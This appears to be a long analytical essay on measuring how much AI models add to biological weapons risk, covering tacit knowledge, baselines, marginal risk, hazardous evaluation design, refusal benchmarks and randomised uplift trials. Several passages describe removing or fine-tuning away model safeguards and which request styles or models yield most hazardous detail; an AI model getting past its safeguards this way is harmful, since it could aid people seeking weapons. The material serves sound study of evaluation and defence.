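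Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly when they treat it as tips that somebody could write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it, and some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team separates. An organisation's working habits can also help or hinder learning, and covert programmes usually adopt habits that hinder it because they are trying to avoid detection. She also argues that new tools bring their own problems, which take new expertise to solve (summarised in George Mason University, 2024).

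In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) take nearly the opposite view. They argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger by wrongly assuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb in 2011 without formal expertise, along with earlier efforts to document laboratory work on viruses step by step, to identify the elements of success in a technical project that a model can put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They also criticize existing tests for overlooking help to people who are already skilled. The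 example of the 20 biologists suggests that this omission could be serious.

Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. A model's accurate guidance shows that the steps can be put into words, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley claims that people fail even with accurate instructions, and a dialogue with a model cannot test that. The Norwegian case does test it, but with explosives, which are not alive and don't become contaminated. The case is also awkward evidence for an argument about AI, because the Norwegian succeeded without a language model. If determined amateurs can already manage with ordinary sources, the existing risk is higher than those who emphasize tacit knowledge suppose, but a model may have less to add.

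The Soviet case has limits too. The staff at Stepnogorsk had to produce a weapon in quantity at a particular plant, and a small group with a more modest aim might not need everything they lacked. The staff eventually filled the gaps in their knowledge through access to people who could answer questions and see what was going wrong. A model can answer questions at any hour, but it can identify problems in the user's work only from what the user tells or shows it.

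*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a Belfer Center report, falls between the two positions. It predicts that models will substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire, while laboratories, trained staff, equipment and the need to test results will remain barriers, though weakening ones. In the worked example, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably leave the third chance close to 0.01 and add a fourth stage for making all the parts of a project work together. Brent and McKelvey would raise the third chance substantially. More argument about history is unlikely to settle which of them is right about novices, but observing novices at the bench, as Hong and colleagues did in their trial, might settle it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants evidence from observing working scientists who use AI in their experiments. That evidence would be more informative about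 trained people than about the beginners who worry developers most.

### Choosing the baseline

Lewis and colleagues hold that information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. For an AI model, "already available" could mean several things. In the table, a new model gives the novice a 0.9 chance of success at the first stage and leaves the other two stages unchanged, so the overall chance with the model is always 0.0018.

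| What the novice would otherwise use | Chance at first stage | Overall chance | Effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.2 | 0.0004 | Multiplies it by 4.5 |
| Internet search | 0.5 | 0.001 | Multiplies it by 1.8 |
| Last year's model | 0.85 | 0.0017 | Adds about 6% |
| An equally good open-weight model | 0.9 | 0.0018 | None |

The same model could thus appear seriously dangerous in one report and harmless in another, without either report being wrong. The appropriate baseline depends on the decision. A developer about to release a model needs to know what the release will change, so it should compare the model with the best tool already available to attackers. A government asking whether language models as a whole have made attacks easier should compare them with internet search, because earlier language models are part of what it is assessing.

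Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large change. If four successive models raise the first chance from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each raises the overall chance by at most 20%, but together they raise it by 80%. Every developer could truthfully call its contribution small. Open-weight models make this worse because the first one to reach a given level becomes a permanent part of the baseline, so developers of later models at that level can say they added nothing.

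A baseline also has to cover each stage. Last year's model may be nearly as good as the new one at planning but much worse at laboratory work. If the new model also raised the third chance from 0.01 to 0.03, the overall chance would be more than three times what last year's model allowed. An evaluator who had compared only the models' planning would still report 6%.

### The defence that it is already public

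People who think the danger is exaggerated often reply that a model only repeats what anyone can read. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) put this defence more carefully, arguing that anyone who wants to ban powerful open models on biological grounds should have to show both that the models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn notes that the main obstacle to making atomic bombs is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone.

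Both requirements are reasonable, but 1a3orn's arithmetic for the second is too simple. 1a3orn argues that if a lack of knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only that 0.1%, but difficulties that come one after another don't add up in this way. In the worked example, nearly all the difficulty lies in the laboratory, and help with planning still multiplies the chance of success by 1.8, from 10 in 10,000 to 18 in 10,000. That is a tiny absolute increase, but whether it is negligible depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do.

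The usual answer to the first requirement is that a model helps people even when it only finds, combines and corrects public information. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) argued that people constantly ask models for things they could have looked up, because asking is easier, and that how easy a task seems affects whether people attempt it. They did not claim that models provide information people couldn't get elsewhere.

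1a3orn responded by imagining a world in which internet search arrived only in 2020. Biosecurity researchers in that world could have written the same paragraph about search engines and printed journals, and hardly anyone would think it sufficient reason to ban search. This is a good objection to treating convenience as proof of danger. But convenience may still matter, since search engines presumably did make some harmful projects easier, and society accepted that in exchange for their benefits. Neither the defence that a fact is public nor the reply that a model makes it easier to use therefore works as a general rule, and someone has to measure how much easier the model makes it.

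The value of a model correcting a beginner's mistakes is the least certain part of the reply. A correction may save weeks of work, but the models of 2023 also produced false references and facts. Gopal and colleagues found that their participants lost considerable time to these errors, so a beginner using such a model might have done better with a textbook.

Some developers go further and say that certain steps involve knowledge that nobody can find through a search engine or in a textbook. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Congress this in 2023 and added that the models of the time could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Biosecurity experts working with his company had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. 1a3orn objected that outsiders could see the conclusion but not the evidence, and asked whether the experts had also spent 150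 hours looking for the same knowledge on the internet. If they hadn't, they couldn't reliably judge how much the models added to what was already online.

### A conclusion without a comparison

The study by Gopal and colleagues shows how much a missing baseline can weaken a study. They recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists and spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers chose because they thought it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. Each participant put openly malicious questions to the ordinary version of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released, and to a version that had been altered to stop refusing. Participants could also search the web to follow up the answers.

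The ordinary version refused almost every openly malicious request, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. The researchers checked the conversations against a private list of the information an attacker would need. No participant obtained all of it, although one came very close. All but one participant said the altered version was much more helpful. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the models' original safeguards were.

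This design compares a model that refuses with one that doesn't, which is a sensible way to test how much information safeguards block and whether they survive the release of a model's weights. But the study had no group with internet search alone, so it couldn't measure what the model adds beyond internet search. Suppose participants found 8 of 10 items on such a checklist. The model added little if people with only a search engine would have found 7, and a great deal if they would have found 2, and the study's results are compatible with either. The results also concern only information, so at best they bear on the first stage of the worked example.

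1a3orn made this criticism soon after the paper appeared and found the same gap in an earlier, widely cited exercise in which students without graduate training in science questioned several chatbots about pandemics. 1a3orn checked every reference on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper about open models and reported that, apart from unpublished company evidence, the case rested on this one experiment, which had no control group. Gopal and colleagues had also given the altered model extra training on virology papers, so its answers might have owed more to the papers than to the model. In a revised version of their study, they stated that the extra training had made no appreciable difference, but 1a3orn pointed out that they reported no comparison to support this.

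In the discussion below *Propaganda or Science*, one of the study's authors agreed that a search-only group would have made the work more rigorous, and that without one the study didn't show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The author stood by the main claim about future models. That claim may well be right, but it depends on a forecast of what models will be able to do, and the experiment added little support for the claim beyond showing that safeguards are easy to remove. An employee of SecureBio, where several of the authors worked, added there that people in the field often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must make their published reasoning exceptionally clear and open to being proved wrong.

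### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the demand for a comparison into a general method. They define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. An analyst using their framework takes six steps:

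1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the defences that exist without them
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk
5. consider how easily society could defend against the addition
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

The first four steps supply roughly the inputs to the uplift formula. The fifth accounts for changes in defences, which the formula leaves out. Defences can improve once people see a new threat, and AI may help improve them.

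Using this framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, the harm had already been demonstrated, and there were few plausible defences. They found the evidence on biological misuse insufficient. They cited two early studies in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information, and noted that a lack of information might not be a major barrier.

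Kapoor and colleagues also applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six was the study by Gopal and colleagues, which neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot establish on its own that open models have made society less safe. A study that fails to show marginal risk also doesn't show that there is none, especially if developers have since built more capable models than the one it tested.

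Under the framework, an analyst who uses a closed model as the baseline has to ask how well its safeguards work, because users sometimes get past them. If they often do, releasing an equally capable model openly adds less risk than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of risk. They also say it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness or the downsides of keeping the model closed.

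## Designing tests that do not create the hazard

Evidence of marginal risk has to come from tests, but a test can produce material more dangerous than its result. That material can remain on the testers' computers even if they publish only a harmless percentage. Evaluators checking whether a model has the knowledge an attacker needs must write questions about that knowledge. Even without answers, the questions can guide a beginner's study by showing what specialists think is worth knowing. A developer who wants to know how harmful a model could become may train a version to be as harmful as possible, and must then guard it against theft. Researchers testing whether software can design poisons may end up with a list of poisons.

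### A drug company's list of toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, produced such a list while preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. The organisers had asked how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's software normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic, but Fabio Urbina, a scientist there, and Sean Ekins, the chief executive, made it search for them instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program generated 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. These included known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules, some of which the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina told Chemistry World that some of these predictions would be wrong.

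In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins writes that the company did not make or test any of the molecules, or investigate whether anyone could make the unfamiliar ones. The software had rediscovered a known nerve agent, and the team took that as both validation and a reason to stop. Urbina and Ekins then wrote a commentary with two specialists in dual-use research, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022 after months of review. They had been careful about details from the start, but the journal and its reviewers asked them to remove many more. After publication, some people emailed to ask for the molecules, which Ekins says the company would never share.

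In Bostrom's terms, the team withheld the data hazard and published the idea hazard. Much of the debate that followed was about how new the idea was. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that almost anyone who had worked in computational drug design already knew that such software could be used to cause harm. He thought it very unlikely that a chemical weapon designed by AI would ever be more than a theoretical threat, and he worried that frightening headlines would lead to regulation that hampered research without making anyone safer. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes about scientific ethics, told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are so toxic that more toxic ones might make no real difference.

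Shahar Avin, who studies extreme risks at Cambridge, agreed that the experiment was an obvious one to try. But he thought it showed how far the field was behind in responsible innovation, because the idea had come to the team only as an afterthought. The team's surprise is also evidence against von Csefalvay's claim that practitioners all knew. If he was nevertheless mostly right, skilled chemists learned little from the commentary that could help them do harm, and they got little warning from it either. Most of its effect would then have been on people outside the field who read about it in the news, for whom the danger was an attention hazard. The emails show that the publicity attracted requests for the molecules, though not who sent them or why. On the benefit side, the team briefed the White House's science office, and Filippa Lentzos, one of the two specialists, hoped the work would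 be a starting point for policy.

Commentators also disagreed about what the experiment had established. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist, told Scientific American that once the team could demonstrate a potential threat, it was obliged not to go further. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, citing the gap between theory and practice in past weapons programmes, said regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help produce a weapon. Her objection to the evidence is sound, but the most direct way to answer it would be to make the molecules and test them. Not doing so made the experiment defensible but limited what it could prove.

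### Neighbouring knowledge and private questions

An evaluator can avoid asking a dangerous question by asking one close to it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, did this with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that precedes or resembles the dangerous kind. Questions judged too sensitive were removed before the set was made public. Any laboratory could then give the same test to any model and compare the scores.

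Researchers have also used the WMDP questions as a target for unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. One method lowered a model's score on the questions while largely preserving its general abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that the lower score does not show that the hazardous ability is completely gone or will not return.

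Filtering makes such a set safer to publish, but it also removes the questions that would reveal most about how dangerous a model is. Multiple choice makes the test even less informative, because a model only has to recognise a correct answer, while an attacker would need it to produce one. And once the questions are public, developers may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Proxy tasks at the laboratory bench are also imperfect measures of danger. A harmless organism may need many of the same skills as a dangerous one but be easier or harder to work with, and volunteers in a university laboratory don't have to hide what they are doing or find their own supplies.

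Evaluators who want to ask harder questions can keep them private. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The test is private, and it is also a proxy because it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a newer model, Beam, among the highest performers on the knowledge the test measures, but the report used only the 107 questions that don't require images. Most of the full test requires images, so that result can't be compared directly with the earlier scores.

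Test questions that are kept private are less likely to end up in training data or be used as a study guide. But most outsiders then can't check whether the questions are well chosen or the marking is right, so they have to trust the people who wrote the test, and how useful a published score is depends on the rules for reporting it.

Many developers combine both approaches. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which accompanied the release of an open-weight coding model, sorts its biological tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests of work that corresponds directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. Meta's model consistently did no better than three open-weight models that anyone could already download, so the company concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can repeat the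 public tests, but not the private high-risk tests that are most relevant to that conclusion.

### Training for the worst case inside the company

Testing a model as it stands isn't enough if its developer plans to release the weights, since anyone could then train it further. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and compared the results with other open-weight and closed models.

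*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the altered model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High", the capability level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's published safety assessment, the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach High in either field even after this training. Paper Notes' summary of the study adds that gpt-oss did not substantially advance what open-weight models could already do, and that OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

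This is a more direct test than any question set, because it builds the dangerous model that people fear and measures what it can do. Keeping the altered model inside the company also keeps it from the attackers whose abilities the study was estimating. However, a half-hearted effort to make the model dangerous would produce a reassuring score, and a company that wants to release the model has a reason to accept that score. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to examine its method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, received an early draft of the study along with other information. It reviewed the method but did not try to assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

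The estimate also reflects the training methods available in August 2025. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can still apply newer ones, so "worst case" means the worst that OpenAI could achieve at the time. Similarly, the comparison with o3 showed that gpt-oss added little to what people could do with the models available that summer, but it can't show what a similar release would add today.

Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning in its 2026 report because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It plans to explore such training in future evaluations. Meta thereby avoided creating a dangerous model, but its assumption is doubtful for open weights, because one skilled person can alter a model and post it online for people without that skill to download.

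### What three benchmarks published in 2026

Most research groups cannot train a worst-case model or guard one. They write benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and must decide how much of each to release. Three papers from 2026 take different approaches to release.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 52 models refuse dangerous biological requests and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, including 398 that a model should refuse for ordinary users. Individual models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of those 398. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) graded how much detail five systems gave in response to 480 risky prompts, on a four-step scale from refusal to a complete procedure. Depending on the system, 9.2% to 64.0% of answers contained at least some technical detail, but fewer than 6% of any system's answers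 gave a complete procedure.

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) created the benchmark SPIKE-Bench because refusals and written answers can't show whether a model's protein sequence is dangerous or gibberish. They asked 32 models for toxin-like proteins and ran the answers through publicly available prediction software. Depending on the model, 0% to 50.7% of responses contained a sequence that passed every check for plausibility and toxicity. When language models judged the same answers by reading them, the best judge caught only 17.5% of the sequences the software had flagged.

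| | BioTIER, by Marshall and colleagues | BioDisclose, by Zhu and colleagues | SPIKE-Bench, by Quan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | Categories of risk, scores for each model | Outlines of the scenarios, redacted templates, grading rules, scoring code, overall results | Scoring code, code for training a protective filter, scores for each model |
| On request | Prompts, for organisations with a record in AI safety research | Unredacted prompts, sensitive details, the most complete answers | Prompts, the trained filter |
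| Held back | A reserve set of prompts, the subject of one theme | No category outright | Every generated sequence that passed the checks |
| Case for publishing | Developers need a shared line between dangerous and harmless biology | Each item's value for checking the work must outweigh the added risk of misuse | Attackers can already exploit the gap with public tools, but defenders lack an equivalent |

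All three groups restrict their full prompts, but the information each made public carries a different risk. BioTIER's results include one dangerous theme that most models answered every time. Marshall and colleagues disclosed this gap but identified the theme only by a code, which is a sensible way to limit an attention hazard, though it prevents readers from judging how serious the gap is. They also maintain a public tracker of refusal rates, hoping that developers will compete to do well on both halves of the test. The tracker also lets a malicious user see which models refuse least, and they warn in the paper that such a user could try different models to find a permissive one.

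Zhu and colleagues carefully redacted individual prompts, but their overall results still report which styles of request drew out the most information. Developers can use that finding to strengthen their safeguards, but it is also the part of the paper most useful to someone trying to get past them.

Quan and colleagues recognise that software that rates how dangerous sequences are could also help someone choose among them. They give this as a reason for restricting the prompts and the trained filter, but it applies most directly to the scoring code, which is public. Their better answer is that they used only existing public tools and chose not to develop a more powerful predictor. They also offer the most specific benefit to defenders. With their filter in place, no more than 0.5% of any model's responses passed the checks, and the filter blocked only 1% of harmless protein requests. But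 their case still depends on the claim that attackers could already do this, which doesn't address the risk of drawing attention to it.

### Passing without the ability, failing with it

None of these precautions guarantees that the test measures the danger. Suppose that 10 of 100 models could really help someone do serious harm (these numbers are invented). Nine of those 10 pass a proxy test, but so do 27 of the 90 harmless models. A quarter of the 36 models that pass are therefore dangerous, compared with one of the 64 that fail. Failing the proxy is fairly good evidence that a model is harmless, but most models that pass are harmless too. An evaluator could work this out only by knowing which 10 models were dangerous, which would require the test that the proxy was supposed to replace.

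The Virology Capabilities Test illustrates both kinds of error. Experts answer about a fifth of the questions in their own fields correctly, though they presumably run experiments successfully, so people with real ability can score low. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high, but Hong and colleagues found no significant overall benefit to novices from mid-2025 models in their laboratory trial. The test may still measure something important, such as whether a model can suggest why an experiment failed, but it doesn't measure whether a person can carry out the suggestion.

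Two proxies for the same danger can also rank models differently, so a company that relies on only one may misjudge which model is most dangerous. Meta gave four open-weight models the WMDP questions on cybersecurity and a set of 40 hacking challenges. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the questions (70.5%) but solved the fewest challenges (7), while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest on the questions (61.4%) and solved the most challenges (11). With so few models and such small differences, this may be partly chance.

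Failure is particularly hard to interpret because a model may be unable to do a task or may decline to do it. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, which may partly explain why it solved none of the hardest ones. In SPIKE-Bench, five models refused more than 90% of the requests and had very low scores, while nine others scored below 5% because they wrote poor proteins. The two groups might behave very differently if someone found a way around the refusals. Refusal rates alone are also a poor guide to ability, since ten models refused nothing and the share of their responses that passed every check ranged from zero to 24.4%.

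An evaluator can reduce these errors by choosing a task that is easier than the dangerous one and that no attacker could skip. If a model fails such a task despite a serious attempt, it probably can't do the dangerous one either. That result helps support an inability claim, in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. The test doesn't help much once models begin to pass, because passing the easier task doesn't show whether a model can do the dangerous one.

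At that point somebody has to examine the link between the proxy and the danger, which raises the same dilemma as the toxic molecules. Quan and colleagues say they deliberately did no laboratory validation, to avoid creating sequences they had verified to be harmful, but they list expert or laboratory validation of the flagged sequences as future work. Each position is reasonable by itself. Without validation, nobody knows how many of the flagged sequences are toxic, but a full validation would produce a list of the ones that are.

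Researchers could test the prediction software on harmless proteins, but this would show only whether it can identify a plausible protein, not whether it can identify a toxic one. They could also compare its predictions with published findings on known toxins, as long as the software wasn't trained on the same examples. Neither check covers the new designs that cause the most concern.

### When to stop trusting a proxy

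The clearest sign that a proxy has stopped being informative is that nearly every model gets the same score. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, so that half of the test now identifies a few overcautious models and barely distinguishes the rest. Scores can also bunch well below 100%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related set of questions about laboratory work with disease-causing organisms, only one percentage point separated the five leading models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. SecureBio puts the median expert below 31% on that test. Once most leading models have passed the experts, beating them no longer distinguishes one model from another, and a further rise in the score doesn't show how much more a novice could do.

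A score may also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. If a model does much better on published questions than on similar unpublished ones, it has probably seen the published ones. Marshall and colleagues hold back some of their prompts to check for this. They also repeated their test on four leading models within weeks and found that the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, so the earlier scores for those three were already out of date. The companies had probably changed their safeguards, since the way the models refused had changed too.

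A third warning is that similar tests give very different results for the same model. gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts on BioTIER, more than any other open-weight model, but only 2.7% on SPIKE-Bench. Both figures may be accurate, because the two sets of prompts cover different subjects, but neither measures how often the model refuses dangerous biology prompts in general.

The hypothetical team can prepare for these problems before it recruits anyone. It can try its tasks on a few trained biologists and a few beginners, and drop any task that both groups complete or that neither can. It can also ask specialists privately which steps of the dangerous work each task represents and which steps no harmless task could represent. If attackers are most likely to fail at the missing steps, the team should say so when it reports its result, without naming those steps.

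## Running trials of how much language models help people

Once the hypothetical team has chosen its harmless tasks, it still has to show that any difference in performance comes from the model. Volunteers who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or better informed than those who don't, so the team assigns people at random, half to a model plus the internet and half to the internet alone. If the groups are large enough, chance spreads talent, motivation and prior knowledge roughly evenly between them, and any sizeable gap in performance is probably due to the model. The study by Gopal and colleagues had no internet-only group for comparison.

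The team can ask its volunteers for a written plan, answers to questions, or lab work, and the choice largely determines what the result means. A plan shows whether someone can find the necessary steps and put them in order, but a specialist has to judge whether it would work, and a fluent model can make a weak plan read well. Questions are easier to mark, and each volunteer can attempt many, but each covers only a small part of a project. Lab work tests whether people can carry out what they have read, but it is slow and expensive, and if few novices finish, the researchers have very little data.

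RAND and OpenAI published two of the best-known early trials in 2024. Neither involved a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues group both with studies of planning and finding information. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that early controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models helped people substantially more than the internet did.

When a trial finds no significant effect, readers who think the danger is exaggerated will say that careful researchers looked for an effect and didn't find one, while more worried readers will answer that the trial was too small to detect it. Suppose that 4 of 20 volunteers succeed with the internet alone and 8 of 20 succeed with a model. The success rate has doubled, but if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 30% of the time. The researchers would have to report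 no statistically significant difference, which a headline writer might shorten to "no difference". It is better to ask which effects a small trial's data make implausible and which they leave open.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial so far, in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Earlier public laboratory trials had ten or fewer participants or were short. Most of the 153 volunteers were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. After all of them took a four-hour course in using language models, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to models and 76 to have only the internet. The group with access could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off.

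The volunteers attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus that does not cause disease, and measured RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and made them pick materials from a list that included irrelevant items. The volunteers could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

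The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to models would occur by chance about three times in four.

Only nine volunteers finished, so a few people could have changed the result. If two more in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8% and it would have outperformed the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is therefore wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

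The trial still makes very large effects implausible. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At 40.4%, about 31 people in the model group would have succeeded, but only four did. Models of mid-2025 did not make a large share of these beginners competent within eight weeks.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If a model doubled the odds of finishing, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial like theirs would detect an effect of that size only 36% of the time. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The main result therefore can't rule out such a rise, which would be alarming if a great many people made an attempt.

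After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that models help at all is about 86%. An analysis chosen after researchers have seen disappointing data deserves less weight than one they registered beforehand, but several versions of this one gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The researchers conclude that the average benefit for a task is likely to be modest and probably below a 2.6-fold increase.

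Two other results point the same way. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 volunteers who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable, because the people who dropped out may differ between the groups and because testing several tasks raises the chance of a lucky result. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An attacker without a deadline might eventually turn such progress into success, but the trial ended too early to show whether these volunteers would have.

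### Why the models didn't help more

The volunteers' reports suggest that text was a poor substitute for seeing the work done. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, volunteers with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without grew more confident that a model would have helped. Heavier model use did not predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model.

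The models' instructions were often bad, so these results only partly fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that people fail even with good instructions. When volunteers had to assemble DNA, the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Volunteers with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

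Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing that held the volunteers back. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If so, the 2025 trial is weaker evidence for a lasting barrier than it first seemed, because better models could remove one cause of failure. Beginners might still fail to carry out correct advice, and transcripts cannot show whether they would.

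The trial's conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they worked on separate tasks, some simplified, without having to combine them into one project. But they could not study between sessions or ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that models could enable, particularly if developers build tools around the models that are easier for beginners to use.

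### Answers on a computer

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, reported a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. They set eight groups of biology problems related to biosecurity. Ten people from non-technical fields answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet so that each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. Another 47 people with scientific or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer problems, usually one each, either with or without models.

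After adjusting for differences between people and problems, Zhang and colleagues estimate that models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. They describe this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for every wrong one. The share of answers that were right rose by a factor of about 3.4. Even the lower end of the interval is a substantial gain, so this result, unlike the main result of the laboratory trial, is hard to attribute to chance.

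Novices with language models also outscored experts on three of the four sets of questions for which the researchers had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices with only the internet 5.1%. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. The experts had no language models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the higher scores don't mean that a novice with a chatbot is as capable as a virologist.

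Models made no clear difference on one set of problems, and this exception helps to explain the other results. The set was an extended virology design task, on which the internet group scored slightly higher, by 58.2% to 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most important scientific paper. They suspect that participants therefore had to read rather than search for information, which removed much of the advantage a model would have given. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to answer, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

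On many of the tests, a model working alone did better than a novice using one. On a general set of laboratory questions, the best models scored 60.5%, while novices with access to models scored 42.2%. Some volunteers evidently changed a good answer the model had given them, or never asked for one. An attacker with more practice using models might get more help from them, in which case the study underestimates how much they help skilled users.

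The trial has other limits. Ten people supplied all the answers to the written questions, and some volunteers, unlike ordinary novices, had experience in evaluating or prompting language models. Participants all knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found published questions online. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards barely impede misuse. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because a developer might reasonably permit many technical questions that it would block if they came with an openly harmful purpose.

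Both studies can be right. A model can answer a written question by itself, and a volunteer who copies the answer gets full credit, whereas in a laboratory the volunteer has to do the work. Models also had more room to help with the hard written questions, where people using only the internet got about 5% right, than with growing cells, where more than half of those in the laboratory succeeded with the internet alone. Finally, Zhang and colleagues averaged over many separate answers, while the main laboratory outcome required each person to succeed at three tasks in turn, so failure at one task could hide progress on the others.

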